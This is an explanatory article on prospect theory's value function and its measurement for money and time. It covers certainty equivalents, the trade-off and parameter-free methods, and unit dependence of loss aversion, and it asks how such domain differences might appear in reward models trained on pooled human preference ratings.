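# Domain-specific value functions and pooled human ratings in reward-model training

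## Value functions, outcome domains and reward models

In prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, the value function is the curve that turns a gain or a loss into subjective value. Psychologists and economists have estimated this curve mostly from choices about money. Gains and losses of time, health or comfort may follow the same curve or a different one, and a value function that holds for only one kind of outcome is domain-specific. (Reinforcement learning also has a "value function", an estimate of the future reward from a given state. The two share only the name.)

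The question arises in machine learning because developers train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response. Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled ratings of many people on many subjects. If people weigh a bad answer more heavily in medical advice than in casual chat, or if some raters do and others don't, that difference might appear in both the ratings and the fitted model, in the ratings alone, or in neither.

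Experimenters have measured value functions for money many times, but for time less often. The evidence on pooled human ratings consists of mathematical results, indirect signs in preference datasets, and relevant but inconclusive training experiments.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, in which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In prospect theory, people attach value to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and they multiply that value by a decision weight instead of the probability.

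People judge gains and losses against a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral, which can move while the money stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a visitor to a race track who has lost $140 during the afternoon and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if the visitor counts from the present moment, but a chance to break even or end $150 down if the visitor counts from the start of the day. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble more readily when they count from the start of the day.

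Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it is from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same holds for losses. This diminishing sensitivity makes the value function S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains. This asymmetry, called loss aversion, explains why people are reluctant to accept a fair bet on a coin toss.

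Tversky and Kahneman listed "money, time, or number of lives" as outcomes to which the formal version of prospect theory applies, and their best-known example concerns lives. They asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of the students. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and 78 percent of them chose the gamble. The direction of the shift matches the pattern for money, so the S shape seems to extend at least to lives. But two percentages are not enough to determine how curved the value function for lives is, or how much steeper it is for losses. Tversky and Kahneman also allowed for variation, writing that subjective values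 "differ among individuals and attributes".

Numbers came a decade later. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value function as a power function in two parts, where x is the gain or loss counted from the reference point:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x is a loss

The exponents α and β set the curvature for gains and losses, respectively. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and the further it falls below 1, the faster sensitivity diminishes as amounts grow. The multiplier λ expresses loss aversion. To estimate these parameters, the two psychologists recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each and had them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure sums. They fitted the function to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the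 median λ was 2.25.

With these medians, a gain of 100 has the value 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and a loss of 100 has the value −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio shows that the loss weighs 2.25 times as much as the equal gain. Doubling the gain to 200 raises its value to about 105.9, so the second 100 adds about 48, compared with 57.5 for the first. The curve therefore bends only slightly. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling a gain would raise its value by only 41 percent, compared with 84 percent here. Loss aversion is the more striking feature of the data, and it also appeared in the students' choices without any curve-fitting. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202.

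Probability weighting is the remaining part of the theory. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a one-parameter curve,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains; the corresponding figure for losses was 0.69. At 0.61, a 1 percent chance of winning counts as if it were about 5.5 percent, an even chance as 42 percent and a 90 percent chance as 71 percent. In the experiment, the median student valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff, yet valued a 90 percent chance of the same prize at only $131. For gambles with several outcomes, the 1992 version applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. Weighting each probability separately could lead the theory to favour a gamble that is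 plainly worse than its rival.

Caution in choosing between gambles can come from the value function, the weighting of probabilities, or both, so comparing value functions across outcomes requires separating the two. If the value function is a power function, multiplying every amount in a gamble by a constant multiplies the equivalent sure amount by the same constant, which was roughly true in the 1992 data. This makes the comparison easier in one respect, because the exponent does not depend on the unit and an α for minutes can be compared with an α for dollars.

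Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the loss-aversion coefficient λ depends on the scale of the data unless the exponents α and β are equal. For example, a person might have an α of 0.8, a β of 0.9 and a λ of 2 for time measured in hours. If the experimenter records the same choices in minutes, λ drops to about 1.3, though nothing about the person has changed.

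Economists still use 2.25 as a standard value for the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, for example in simulations of financial markets, although it comes from 25 students whose pay did not depend on their choices. (Tversky and Kahneman wrote that, in their experience, paying people according to their choices made little difference with gambles of this type.) The published version of the meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The standard value is therefore somewhat high, but not by much. For differences between domains, the kinds of rewards studied matter more than the average. Of the 185 studies tallied in the working paper, 154 (83 percent) used money as the reward, eight used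 consumption goods and two used health. Time was not listed as a separate category.

### Reward models

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large corpus, and then usually train it on examples of good answers. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. Having people judge every response during training would cost too much, so a reward model scores the responses instead.

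Its training data are comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, A and B, and picks the better one. To get from such choices to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the score the reward model gives a response to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores imply a 50 percent chance that the rater prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the implied chance rises to 73 percent, with two points it is 88 percent, and with three it is 95 percent.

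Developers fit the reward model by choosing scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(d), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, in which case the correction is also larger. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, adding a further penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

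The logistic curve and the value function are easy to confuse because both are S-shaped. The value function converts the size of a gain or loss into subjective value, while the logistic function takes scores that already represent subjective value and converts the difference between them into a probability of choice. The Bradley-Terry formula does not require these scores to rise linearly with the rater's potential gain, so a reward model could in principle reproduce a curved, loss-averse valuation. However, it cannot recover a neutral point from comparisons alone, because a rater who picks A over B may consider both good or both poor, and adding ten points to both scores does not change the predicted choice.

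The formula also has no term for the rater. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and 70 prefer A. The best-fitting gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The gap would be the same whether each person had a 70 percent chance of choosing A, or 70 people firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B. Who the raters are and what they had in mind is hidden context, which affects the ratings but which the reward model does not receive.

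Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *KTO* that most public preference datasets, including SHP and OpenAssistant, contain noisy feedback from many different people whose preferences probably contradict one another to some extent. They add that the groups who gave this feedback do not represent the wider population.

### The value function for text

The same paper applies prospect theory to language-model training through KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method whose loss function is modelled on the value function for monetary gambles. In place of dollars, KTO uses the reward implied by the language model itself, which is how much more probable training has made a response, on a logarithmic scale. Ethayarajh and colleagues keep the value function and its reference point but leave out probability weighting, because a person judging a response does not see the full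 range of responses the model might have given, or their probabilities.

In a section on future work, they concede that the borrowed curve is "almost certainly different" from the way people perceive the relative goodness of text. They then ask which value functions and reference points best describe people's perception of language, and "how do they vary across domains and individuals?" They give no estimate of α or λ for text, but their conjecture is plausible because a sum of money has an obvious size and usually an obvious zero, whereas a paragraph has neither. However, they don't define "domains", which has at least two meanings that call for different evidence.

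In the study of decisions, a domain is typically the kind of thing a person gains or loses, such as money, time or health (an outcome domain). Psychologists also write of the "domain" of gains and the "domain" of losses, but those are the two sides of one value function. In a preference dataset, a domain is the subject or type of request, such as coding, medical advice or chat (a task domain). Task domains do not correspond one-to-one with outcome domains. A good answer to a coding question may save its reader hours of work, money or embarrassment, and a good medical answer may protect someone's health and spare them a trip to the doctor. A paid rater who judges either answer may gain or lose nothing by it. An experiment that finds different curves for minutes and for euros therefore gives only a reason to suspect differences between coding and medical ratings. To apply those curves to the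 ratings, a researcher would have to know what outcome the raters had in mind.

Time can be confusing because it can be either the outcome itself, as when a train arrives early or a queue grows, or the delay before another outcome. *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) compared "utility under risk" with "utility over time". Every outcome in its two experiments was a sum of money, so it did not compare the value of money with the value of time. In half of the questions the money was uncertain, and in the other half it was certain but partly delayed. For gains, the value function was concave under risk and straight over time. For losses, it was convex or straight under risk and concave over time. Most participants were loss averse in both settings, more strongly under risk.

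These results do not measure how people value a lost hour, but they matter for studies of that question because the curve for money changed when only the setting of the choice changed. If an experiment compared gambles for money with guaranteed waiting times, both the outcome and the setting would vary, and researchers could not tell which caused a difference. Health studies have a related problem. Extra years of life are an amount of time gained, but they also lie in the future, and impatience alone can make the later years seem worth less.

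The question about "individuals" also needs care, because people can differ from one another without any one person differing across domains, and vice versa. If one person has a λ of 1.5 for money and 2.5 for time, and another has the reverse, the average is 2.0 in both domains. Comparing averages would show no domain difference, although both people have a large one. If instead everyone were half a point more averse to losing time than to losing money, the averages would differ, but people would rank in the same order of loss aversion in both domains.

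Some studies find that people's parameters in two settings are strongly correlated, while others find no correlation. Gächter (2021) measured loss aversion in choices with and without risk. On average it was higher without risk, but the two measures were strongly correlated across people. Abdellaoui and colleagues also found different averages for risk and for delay, but no correlation between the two. Measurement error makes such null results harder to interpret. When the students in the 1992 experiment priced the same gamble again in a later session, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average with the earlier ones. If repeated answers about the same gamble correlate this weakly, answers about two different outcomes can't correlate much more strongly, even if each person's underlying values are identical for both. Measurement error has less effect on estimates that combine many choices.

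A reward model trained on pooled ratings is more likely to learn differences between task domains than differences between raters. The prompt is part of the input and usually shows whether the request concerns code or medicine, so the model can learn to score the two by different standards if raters, taken together, apply different standards. The input normally doesn't identify the rater. Gächter found that loss aversion rises with age, income and wealth and falls with education, so the make-up of a pool of raters could shift its ratings, provided that loss aversion measured in experiments has some counterpart in judgements of text. The hardest case is when raters' standards change between domains in opposite directions. If half the raters are stricter about errors in medical answers than in code, and the other half are the reverse, the prompt identifies the task, but the input doesn't show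 which half gave a rating.

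## How a value function is measured for money and for time

Researchers can't observe a value function directly, so they infer it from people's choices. They often do this by finding a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount a person considers exactly as good as the gamble. For example, if someone is indifferent between 27 minutes off a tedious task for certain and an even chance of 60 minutes off or nothing, the gamble's certainty equivalent for that person is 27 minutes. With enough such answers, researchers can trace the curves for gains and losses and estimate how much steeper the loss curve is.

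### Finding a certainty equivalent

Experimenters often find the sure amount by bisection, a series of choices between two options in which each choice halves the range of possible answers. They could instead ask people to name the amount, but people contradict themselves less when they choose between two options.

Suppose a person's value function for gains of time is v(x) = x^0.88, with x in minutes, and the person gives an even chance a decision weight of 0.5. The experimenter first offers a choice between 30 minutes for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 60 minutes or nothing. The person takes the 30 minutes, so the gamble's certainty equivalent must be below 30, and the experimenter next offers 15 minutes for certain.

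| Sure gain offered (minutes) | The person takes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | the sure gain | 0 to 30 |
| 15 | the gamble | 15 to 30 |
| 22.5 | the gamble | 22.5 to 30 |
| 26.25 | the gamble | 26.25 to 30 |
| 28.1 | the sure gain | 26.25 to 28.1 |

The exact answer is 60 × 0.5^(1/0.88), or about 27.3 minutes. With a straight-line value function, it would be 30 minutes. A person with the same exponent and decision weight for money would make the same five choices about a gamble on €60 and end up at about €27.30.

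Curvature therefore changes the answer by less than three minutes, so the experimenter has to measure finely to detect it. The range left after five choices is compatible with any α between 0.84 and 0.91. After four choices, the range still extended up to 30, so an almost straight value function would also have fitted.

Kemel and Travers (2016), in *Comparing attitudes toward time and toward money in experience-based decisions*, stopped the bisection when the range was narrower than two minutes or five euros, about 3 percent of the largest possible gain (an hour or €150). They then repeated the choices at both ends of the range to catch mistakes. Their example is a gamble with a 25 percent chance of saving 60 minutes, a 25 percent chance of saving 30, and a 50 percent chance of saving nothing. It saves 22.5 minutes on average, but an imaginary participant considers it as good as saving 28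 minutes for certain.

### Separating curvature from probability weighting

A certainty equivalent of 27.3 minutes does not prove that the value function is curved. A person with a straight value function would give the same answer if an even chance had a decision weight of 0.455 instead of 0.5. Doubling the stakes would not distinguish this person from one with a curved value function, because both would consider a gamble on 120 minutes or nothing as good as 54.6 minutes for certain.

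They do differ on gambles whose lower outcome is above zero. For an even chance of 60 or 30 minutes, the person with the curved value function has a certainty equivalent of 44.7 minutes, and the person with the straight one 43.6. Experimenters therefore keep the probability fixed and vary both amounts. If x is the larger gain, with probability p, and y the smaller, prospect theory implies that the certainty equivalent G satisfies

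v(G) = w(p) × (v(x) − v(y)) + v(y).

Since p never changes, w(p) is one unknown number, and the experimenter can estimate it together with α without assuming anything about the rest of the weighting curve. If p varied, the experimenter would have to either estimate a separate w(p) for each probability or choose a formula for w, and an unsuitable formula could distort the estimate of α.

Ignoring probability weighting can badly distort the estimate. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, fitted power functions to the same students' answers in two ways. The median α for gains of money was 0.72 when they allowed for probability weighting and 0.58 when they did not. The analysis alone produced this gap, which would look like a substantial finding if it appeared between two outcome domains.

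Still, the two people in the example differ by only about a minute on the gamble that distinguishes them, and real answers are noisy. Abdellaoui and colleagues reanalysed part of the data from their 2013 comparison of risk and delay to check whether their estimates of curvature and weighting had affected each other. For the gambles on gains, they used each person's certainty equivalent for a gamble between the largest prize and nothing to replace the decision weight in all the other equations. This left only the curvature to estimate, and their conclusions held.

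### The trade-off method

The trade-off method uses questions chosen so that the decision weights cancel out. People compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure amount. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) introduced the method in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*.

In the experiment on money, participants imagined investing in a foreign country where one of two candidates would win an election. The common investment paid 80,000 marks if candidate 1 won and 100,000 if candidate 2 won. A new investment paid only 10,000 if candidate 1 won, and participants stated the amount, x₁, that it would have to pay if candidate 2 won for the two investments to be equally attractive. In the next question, x₁ replaced the 100,000 marks in the common investment, everything else stayed the same, and participants stated a new amount, x₂.

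If π is the decision weight of a victory for candidate 2, and amounts are in thousands, the two answers imply

π × (v(x₁) − v(100)) = (1 − π) × (v(80) − v(10))

π × (v(x₂) − v(x₁)) = (1 − π) × (v(80) − v(10)).

The right-hand sides are identical, so v(x₂) − v(x₁) equals v(x₁) − v(100) for any π. Each answer therefore marks another step of equal value along the curve. Wakker and Deneffe didn't tell the participants how likely each candidate was to win, and didn't need to know what the participants believed about it. For the 13 finance researchers whose answers they kept, the average sequence was 100, 215, 345, 503 and 709. The steps grow from 115 to 206, so the researchers needed larger and larger increases to gain the same additional value, as a concave value function predicts.

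A second experiment used years of life instead of money, and participants chose between two operations instead of two investments. Participants' certainty equivalents showed significantly more caution about years of life than about money. The trade-off answers showed similar curvature for both, so Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution came from how people dealt with the risk. If they had relied on certainty equivalents and ignored probability weighting, they would have wrongly reported that the two value functions differed.

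The method takes more questions, the gambles are harder to picture, and each answer feeds into the next question, so an early mistake affects the later ones. The experimenter also cannot control how large the amounts become. The analysis of the life-years experiment excluded four participants because no number of years would have satisfied them in the last question. The limit would be lower still for minutes in a laboratory, since nobody can leave a one-hour session more than an hour early. Because the method treats gains and losses separately, it cannot measure loss aversion.

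### Measuring the whole curve without a formula

The 2007 study by Abdellaoui and colleagues was the first to measure the value function for gains and losses together without assuming its mathematical form. In the study, 48 economics students near Paris made hypothetical choices about sums in French francs.

The experimenters first looked for a probability with a decision weight of exactly 0.5. They used trade-off questions to find three losses equally spaced in value, and then found the probability at which a student was indifferent between the middle loss for certain and a gamble between the outer two. That probability must have a weight of 0.5, because the middle loss is halfway in value between the other two. The median probability with this weight was 0.59 for losses and 0.60 for gains.

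Once this probability is known, a single question can find the loss whose value is halfway between the values of two others. The experimenters gave a loss of 100,000 francs the value −1. They then asked each student for the sure loss that seemed as bad as a gamble, at the student's own probability, between losing 100,000 francs and losing nothing. That sure loss had the value −0.5. Repeating the procedure between that loss and zero gave the loss with the value −0.25, and the experimenters continued in this way through eleven points, many of them close to zero.

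To connect losses with gains, the experimenters took a loss L with a known value, −0.25, and asked three more questions:

- Which larger loss, M, makes an even chance of losing M or nothing as bad as losing L for certain?
- Which gain, H, makes an even chance of winning H or losing M as good as no change?
- Which sure gain, G, is as good as an even chance of winning H or nothing?

The answers imply that G has the value +0.25, which exactly offsets the value of L. The weight of an even chance of a loss affects both of the first two answers equally, so it cancels. The weight of an even chance of a gain cancels in the same way in the last two. The experimenters then filled in the curve for gains by further halving between G and zero.

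A power function fitted the median data almost perfectly, with exponents of 0.75 for gains and 0.74 for losses. This is good evidence for the power form, at least for money. The curve bends more than one with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, possibly because the sums were so large (100,000 francs was more than a year's income for these students). Students also stated the probability at which they would accept a gamble between a gain and a loss of equal measured value. Prospect theory implies the same probability for every such pair, but the medians ranged from 0.52 for the smallest pair to 0.64 for the largest.

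*Measuring loss aversion under ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) proposes a simpler method of this kind that also works when people don't know the probabilities. This is often the case in everyday gambles with time. A commuter, for example, rarely knows the exact chance of a delay.

### The three-step method

Parameter-free measurement is slow, and every error stays visible in the curve. Assuming a formula makes it possible to use fewer questions and smooths out errors. Abdellaoui and colleagues took this course in 2013. They separated the value function into a basic curve u and the multiplier λ, so that v(x) is u(x) for gains and λu(x) for losses, and measured it in three steps:

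1. Gains: u(G) = w⁺(p) × (u(x) − u(y)) + u(y)
2. Losses: u(L) = w⁻(q) × (u(x) − u(y)) + u(y)
3. Loss aversion: λ = −w⁺(p) × u(G\*) / (w⁻(1 − p) × u(L\*))

In the first two lines, G and L are certainty equivalents, x is the more extreme amount in the gamble, with probability p or q, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses. The third line comes from a mixed gamble, which can end in a gain or a loss. The experimenter sets the gain G\* and looks for the loss L\* at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and no change.

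In the Rotterdam experiment, students answered eight questions about gambles on gains, eight on losses and three on mixed gambles, all at even chances. The median student was indifferent between €193.50 for certain and an even chance of €400 or nothing. For an even chance of €600 or €200, the figure was €393.50. The experimenters then used a computer to find the curvature and decision weight that best fit all the answers together. Because p and q were both one half, the weights estimated from the gain and loss questions also applied to the mixed gambles, and a single mixed gamble would have been enough to calculate λ. The Paris experiment used a probability of one quarter for gains and losses, so the experimenters needed extra questions to find the weights for the mixed gambles.

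Suppose the person from the earlier example will accept a gamble with equal chances of gaining 60 minutes and losing some time only if the loss is at most 24 minutes. With decision weights of 0.5 and exponents of 0.88 for gains and losses, λ is 60^0.88 / 24^0.88, or 2.24. If the person answers the same way about €60 and €24, λ for money is also 2.24 under the same weights and exponents. A researcher who assumed a straight value function would estimate λ at 2.5, so an error in curvature also affects the estimate of loss aversion.

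Estimates of λ can vary with the probabilities in a gamble, even when the curvature is correct. In Paris, they were higher when the chance of the gain was three quarters than when it was one half. Prospect theory with a constant λ does not allow this difference, so it is safest to compare λ for money and λ for time only when the mixed gambles used the same probabilities.

More recent work estimates many people's parameters together. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* combines prior knowledge with each person's answers and allows the amount of noise to differ between choices about gains, losses and mixed gambles.

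### Two definitions of loss aversion

Researchers have also tried to define loss aversion without a formula that has λ as a multiplier, and their definitions disagree. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 definition compares whole amounts. A person is loss averse if losing any amount x has more impact than gaining it, that is, if −v(−x) is greater than v(x). The ratio −v(−x)/v(x) then measures how loss averse the person is. *An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) proposes measuring only the sharpness of the kink at the reference point, which is the slope of the value function just below zero divided by the slope just above.

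The 2007 study by Abdellaoui and colleagues did not assume a formula, so both definitions could be applied to the same 48 students. The median was 1.69 for the ratio of whole amounts and 2.54 for the kink. The means were further apart, at 2.04 and 8.27, because the kink is estimated from the smallest gains and losses, where a small error in francs can change the ratio a lot. One student had a kink of 71. The two definitions gave closer counts of loss-averse students, with 39 by whole amounts and 35 by the kink. Under two stricter definitions from other researchers, the count fell to 15 and 13.

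Köbberling and Wakker's definition has the advantage of separating loss aversion from curvature. Under Kahneman and Tversky's definition, loss aversion can change with the size of the stakes if the curves for gains and losses bend differently. In the 2013 estimates for Rotterdam, for example, the kink was 1.99, but the same fitted curve implies that a loss of €1,000 weighs only about 1.70 times as much as a gain of €1,000.

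Choices can also reflect more than loss aversion. According to *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, a person who refuses an even bet to win or lose the same sum may be influenced by differences between gains and losses in probability weighting and diminishing sensitivity, as well as by loss aversion. For instance, Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting curves give an even chance a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. A person with these weights would turn down the bet even with no loss aversion (λ = 1).

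### Why λ can depend on the unit

As Brown and colleagues pointed out, λ depends on the unit when α and β differ. The reason lies in the ratio of a loss to an equal gain, which in the power form is

−v(−x) / v(x) = λ × x^(β − α).

When α and β differ, λ equals the ratio of a loss's weight to that of an equal gain only at x = 1, so λ depends on whether x is measured in minutes or hours. If a person's β exceeds α by 0.1 and their λ is 2 in minutes, losing an hour weighs 2 × 60^0.1, or about 3.0, times as much as gaining one. Their λ in hours is therefore about 3.0.

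Researchers can convert hours into minutes to compare two studies of time, but there is no such conversion between time and money. If λ is 2 for the loss and gain of one euro and 3 for the loss and gain of one hour, we can't conclude anything definite about the two outcome domains from the difference. Comparing the kinks at zero doesn't solve this problem within the power form. When the exponents for gains and losses differ, the ratio of the slopes goes to zero or infinity as x approaches zero, so the kink has no definite size.

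One remedy is to make the exponents equal. Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*, list this kind of symmetry as one way to identify λ, and call the underlying problem "size dependence". When Abdellaoui and colleagues applied each student's exponent for gains to losses as well, the typical estimate of loss aversion hardly changed, but about a third of the students were misclassified. Equal exponents may therefore be acceptable for comparing averages, but not for comparing one person's loss aversion in two domains.

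Another remedy is to divide every outcome by the largest one in the experiment. If the largest is 60 minutes, a gain of 30 minutes becomes 0.5, whether the experimenter measured time in minutes or in half-hours. In the power form, λ is then the ratio of the value of a loss to the value of an equal gain, ignoring sign, at the largest outcome. The person in the example has a λ of 3.0 in either unit.

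Abdellaoui and colleagues went further and replaced the power function with an exponential one. With z for the outcome divided by the largest absolute amount in the task, the basic curve is

u(z) = (1 − e^(−μz)) / μ, if z is zero or a gain

u(z) = (e^(νz) − 1) / ν, if z is a loss.

Positive values of μ and ν make the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, and as they approach zero it becomes a straight line. Both halves have a slope of 1 at the reference point, whatever the values of μ and ν. Multiplying the losses by λ therefore makes the curve λ times as steep for losses as for gains at that point, so λ is Köbberling and Wakker's index, which does not depend on the unit of payment. This holds only if the same largest amount is used for gains and losses.

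For the gamble on 60 minutes or nothing, a μ of about 0.36 gives the same certainty equivalent, 27.3 minutes, as the power function with an exponent of 0.88. If ν is also 0.36, the mixed gamble with a gain of 60 minutes and a loss of 24 gives a λ of about 2.25. In hours the outcomes are 1 and 0.4, but division gives the same values as before, so λ doesn't change. The two functions differ on smaller gambles. For 30 minutes or nothing, the power function gives a certainty equivalent of 13.6 minutes and the exponential function 14.3, because the exponential curve is closer to a straight line near zero.

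This last property means that μ depends on the range of outcomes. An experimenter who offers at most an hour may find a nearly straight curve for time, and one who offers up to €1,000 a clearly curved one for money, because value functions bend less over small stakes. Dividing by the largest outcome removes the unit, but it treats an hour and €1,000 as equally large, and rescaling cannot show whether participants see them that way. Kemel and Travers contrast their sums with those of an earlier study that used time gains of up to an hour and hypothetical payments of up to €1,200. *Time-based versus money-based decision making under risk* (Festjens, Bruyneel and colleagues, 2015) addressed the problem by using relatively small amounts of time and money in one study and large amounts in another.

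### Making gains and losses of time real

Experimenters can reward participants with money by paying them at the end of a session, or with time by changing when the session ends. In *Time as a medium of reward in three social preference experiments*, Noussair and Stoop (2014) gave everyone in a session the same fee, and participants' choices determined how soon they could leave the laboratory. The equal fee matters because if people who stayed longer also earned more, the experimenter would be measuring their attitude to pay as well as to time.

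Noussair and Stoop studied generosity and trust rather than value functions. Abdellaoui and Kemel (2014), in *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units*, measured curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion for time and for money in the same people. According to the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Do People Manage Their Time Like Their Money?*, the outcomes were real changes to the length of the experiment, so participants could leave up to an hour early or have to stay up to an hour longer. The reference point was the expected length of the session. Experimenters usually assume a reference point of zero for money, but spending no time is not a neutral outcome for someone who has come to a laboratory. If a participant expected to finish early, a session of the stated length would already feel like a loss, and the measured curve would be centred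 on the wrong point.

Real losses are easier to arrange with time than with money, because many people will agree to stay an extra hour. Losses of money in these experiments are usually hypothetical. In Paris, Abdellaoui and colleagues let a few randomly chosen participants play a gamble on gains for real, but kept the losses imaginary because few people would volunteer to lose up to €200. A comparison of losses may therefore use real losses for time and imaginary ones for money. How much this matters is unclear. Kemel and Travers used real incentives for both time and money, and found that they reduced errors, more so for money, and otherwise had no effect.

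The harder problem is that time cannot be stored. Someone who wins €20 can spend it next week, but someone who leaves 20 minutes early has to use those minutes right away, so their worth depends on the rest of the day. If a participant's bus leaves once an hour, gaining 20 minutes may be worthless and gaining 40 very valuable. Staying an extra half-hour may be harmless unless it makes the participant late for a class. A fitted curve would treat these jumps as curvature or loss aversion, though they come from a timetable. Lost time is also harder to make up for than lost money. Global Network for Advanced Management gives the example of a weekend in Venice, where a traveler can make up for an overpriced taxi later but not for hours lost in traffic.

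More time isn't always better, either. A person may enjoy a two-hour film and not want a third hour, but all the methods above assume that people prefer a larger gain to a smaller one. Experimenters deal with this by specifying what the time is for. Global Network for Advanced Management describes another experiment in which the scenario was a job with two four-hour sessions at a set salary, and participants chose between options that shortened or lengthened the sessions. Every participant therefore stood to gain or lose the same kind of time, though they would not all use it the same way afterwards.

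Participants may also convert minutes into money at their usual wage. If they then apply their value function for money, and it is a power function, the conversion multiplies every outcome by a constant and leaves the exponents α and β unchanged. Finding the same exponents for time and money would therefore not show that people have a separate value function for time.

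## Laboratory experiments comparing money and time

Leclerc, Schmitt and Dubé (1995) tested whether people take the same risks with time as with the money it is worth, as they would if they converted minutes into money at a fixed rate. People were more averse to risk with losses of time than with losses of money. In prospect theory, the value curve for losses is convex, so losing 60 minutes is less than twice as bad as losing 30, and an even chance of losing 60 minutes or nothing can seem better than losing 30 for certain. Gao, Yang and Qu (2021), in *Diverging effects of subjective prospect values of uncertain time and money*, interpret the 1995 participants' caution as a sign of the opposite pattern, in which each further lost minute hurts more than the one before.

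Their review of later work reports mixed results. Weber and Milliman (1997) also found that participants were cautious about losses of time and took risks with gains, the reverse of the usual pattern for money. But in *The reflection effect in time-related decisions*, which followed the 1995 design, Zushi, Curlo and Thomas (2009) found that participants took risks with losses of time. In *Loss Aversion for time*, a working paper that dates from 2008, Kroll and Vogt (2018) also found that people sought risk in choices about waiting.

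Kroll and Vogt concluded that people experience waiting as a loss, but this assumes that people gamble when they stand to lose time, which is the point in dispute. Choices also depend on the reference point. Suppose someone can wait 45 minutes for certain or take an even chance of waiting 30 or 60. If they compare these options with not waiting at all, every outcome is a loss, and a value function that is convex for losses would lead them to gamble. If they expected to wait an hour, they would instead compare a sure gain of 15 minutes with an even chance of gaining 30, and a value function that is concave for gains would lead them to take the sure gain. People with identical value functions could therefore choose differently because they expected different waits.

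These choices also don't measure loss aversion, despite the working paper's title. When both options are losses, λ multiplies the value of each and cancels out. The choices still depend on curvature and probability weighting, and a difference in weighting alone can change whether a person gambles. Suppose the exponent is 0.88 for losses of both time and money. If an even chance of a loss has a decision weight of 0.45, a gamble between losing 60 minutes and losing nothing is as bad as losing about 24 minutes for certain, so the person would rather gamble than give up 30 minutes. If the weight is 0.55, the gamble is as bad as losing 30.4 minutes for certain, so the person would slightly prefer to give up the 30.

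### Two measurements of the whole theory

In 2021, Gao and colleagues counted only two research teams that had estimated value functions, probability weighting and loss aversion together for time and money under risk. Both teams used certainty equivalents and student participants, but they reached different conclusions about loss aversion.

Abdellaoui and Kemel reported in *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units* that the value function was less concave and loss aversion smaller for time than for money. Most participants overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones for both time and money. Their weighting curves for time were less sensitive to changes in probability and more elevated than those for money.

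To illustrate these two properties with invented numbers, suppose that chances of 10, 50 and 90 percent of gaining money have decision weights of 15, 44 and 79 percent, while the same chances of gaining time have weights of 27, 52 and 77 percent. Raising the chance from 10 to 90 percent adds 64 points of weight for money but only 50 for time, so the curve for time is less sensitive. It is also more elevated, because its weights are higher on the whole. Extra weight on the larger outcome makes a gamble more attractive when the outcomes are gains and less attractive when they are losses. Abdellaoui and Kemel therefore describe their participants as more optimistic about gains of time than gains of money, and more pessimistic about losses of time than losses of money.

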